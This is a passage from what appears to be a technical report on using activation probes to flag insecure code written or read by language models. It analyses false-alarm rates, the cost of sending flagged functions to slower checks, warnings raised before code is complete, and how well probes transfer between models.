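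Only 1.5% of the flags are right. At five minutes per flag, the team would spend 33 hours to find six flaws and would miss four others. If 5% of the functions were vulnerable, about 7% of the flags would be right.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. The next table assumes that the scores of vulnerable and safe functions follow normal distributions with the same spread, placed so that one threshold gives 60% recall and a 40% false positive rate.

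| Recall | False positive rate | Functions flagged | Vulnerable among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 782 | 9 |
| 60% | 40% | 402 | 6 |
| 13% | 5% | 51 | 1.3 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 5 | 0.2 |

A strict threshold produces few enough flags for people to read, but it misses nearly all the flaws, and fewer than one flag in 20 is correct.

The rate on new code could be better or worse than 40%. Every safe function in REVA's test is the fixed version of a vulnerable one, so it handles the same risky operations. Many everyday functions never process untrusted input and may be easier to classify as safe. But REVA was less accurate on PrimeVul's more recent code, and code written by today's models may differ even more from the training data.

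### Sending flagged functions to a costlier check

A probe could be used to select functions for a slower check rather than to make the final decision. Lbath and Amini propose to test this next. The 402 flagged functions would get the slower check, and the other 598 would pass without it.

This concentrates the flaws only slightly. The probe finds six of the ten vulnerable functions, while picking 402 functions at random would find about four. The second check can't recover the four that the probe missed, and it adds false alarms of its own. Cichoń and Dmitruk asked seven models, including some leading commercial ones, to judge both versions in 1,000 fix pairs. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 53%. The table applies their rates, and those of the agentic detectors with GLM-5.3-Flash, to the 402 functions, on the assumption that the second check's errors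 are unrelated to the probe's.

| Second check | Vulnerable functions still flagged | Safe functions still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, asked for a verdict | 5.6 | 332 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked for a verdict | 4.3 | 219 |
| VulTriage | 3.9 | 182 |
| VulAgent | 1.5 | 78 |

With each of these checks, at least 97% of the remaining flags are false alarms. The true share could be higher, because the probe and the second model may both flag a safe function for the same misleading reason. Newer models may do better than the ones in the table.

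Requiring proof would remove most false alarms. An agent could try to build an input that triggers the suspected flaw, and developers would see only the flaws it managed to trigger. Lbath and Amini name such a proof-of-vulnerability check as one option for REVA. The check would probably cost much more per function than a written verdict, so the probe would be used to save money.

How much it saves is easy to work out. Let C be the cost of the second check per function and c the cost of the probe. Checking everything costs C per function, while screening first costs c + 0.402C and finds 60% as many flaws. Compared with checking everything, the cost per flaw found is

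(c/C + 0.402) / 0.6

If the probe were free, screening first would cut the cost of finding each flaw by a third, to 0.67 times the cost without screening. If the probe cost $1.3, as REVA does, and the second check cost $13.3, as VulTriage does, the ratio would be 0.83. Screening first makes each flaw more expensive to find if the probe costs more than a fifth as much as the second check.

This limits what compression can contribute. If a proof-of-vulnerability check costs $1 per function, the ratio is 0.672 with REVA at its present cost and 0.670 with a probe that costs nothing, so a cheaper model would save almost nothing. A more accurate probe would save much more. With 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate, the team would check only 107 of the 1,000 functions, and finding each flaw would cost about 13% as much as it would without screening. If compression lowered recall by even a few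 points, it could easily lose more than it saved.

Screening first still makes sense when a team can't check every function and would otherwise choose at random. Lbath and Amini's planned test fits that situation, since it requires REVA to find more vulnerabilities than the agentic detector alone for a given number of second checks. They also want to learn a separate threshold for each project and type of function, which could reduce false alarms in code that looks risky throughout.

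### Warnings before the code is finished

A probe on the model that writes the code can raise an alarm earlier. Sternfeld and colleagues reached an average AUROC of about 0.70 from the request alone, but the results varied widely by flaw type. AUROC was 0.83 for command injection and 0.78 for SQL injection, but only 0.59 for failing to verify a signature and 0.58 for weak encryption with the DSA algorithm. Such a warning system would mostly catch missing input checks.

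The share of alarms that are false would depend on which requests the probe screens. Sternfeld and colleagues used tasks chosen to elicit flawed code, and in Python, 44 to 61% of the programs written from the original requests either did not work or were insecure. At those rates, about half or more of the alarms would be correct even for a probe with 60% recall and a 40% false positive rate. Most everyday requests carry far less risk, so a larger share of alarms would be false. A false alarm at this stage would cause little trouble if the response were automatic, such as adding a reminder to validate input or having the model write a second version. Sternfeld and colleagues did not test any such response.

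Probes can predict whether code will be correct more accurately than whether it will be secure. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) applied a linear probe to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's activations at the last token of each of 444 programming tasks. The probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would be correct with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, since longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks. The probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the part of each activation that length predicts. This is evidence that a model's activations contain information about code it has yet to write, but insecure code often passes every ordinary test, so a correctness probe could miss it.

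In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) collected activations from six code models as they wrote code. Their method, AutoProbe, uses activations from a sample of layers at the first and last tokens of the response and of the code within it, and learns how much weight to give each. Collecting the activations did not slow the models down, and scoring a piece of code took 0.6 milliseconds. AutoProbe needs the last token, so it can score code only once it is complete.

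AutoProbe classified the security of generated code with 82 to 91% accuracy, compared with 73 to 87% for an earlier probe that always used the last token and last layer. The models' judgments of their own code were uninformative, with accuracy and precision consistent with giving the same verdict every time. The better of two classifiers that read only the finished code scored 2 to 10 points below AutoProbe. Much of what the probe detects is therefore visible in the text.

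AutoProbe is much more accurate than REVA partly because it has an easier target. Vu and colleagues labelled code as insecure when either of two scanners, Bandit or CodeQL, reported a problem, so the probe learned to predict the scanners' output. Anyone can run those scanners on the finished code. Matching the scanners may not help much with harder flaws. In Lbath and Amini's test on PrimeVul, three other scanners were right only 50.8 to 51.3% of the time.

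A monitor that checks every token could stop the model in the middle of a function. It would add little computation, since a linear probe on a 7B model needs about 7,000 operations per token and the model itself needs some 13 billion. The difficulty is again false alarms. If a probe had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each token, it would interrupt 87% of safe 200-token functions. The real share would be lower because neighbouring tokens have related scores, but the threshold would have to be set for whole functions rather than single tokens. Yu and colleagues came closest to such a monitor when they used their probes to correct a model as it wrote, with the mixed results described earlier.

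Engineers also have to update a probe on the writing model whenever that model changes. Vu and colleagues trained AutoProbe on two 7B-class models and applied it to a third with the same number of layers and the same activation size. For Code Llama, F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.52. Transferring a probe between different models is harder than transferring it between two bit widths of one model, but even a single quantised model can need more than one probe. *Disaggregated Quantization* (2026) uses different formats for reading the prompt and for writing, because writing one token at a time is faster with 4-bit weights and higher-precision activations. In such a system, the activations for the request and for the generated code contain different rounding errors, so an engineer would have to train and test a probe on each separately.
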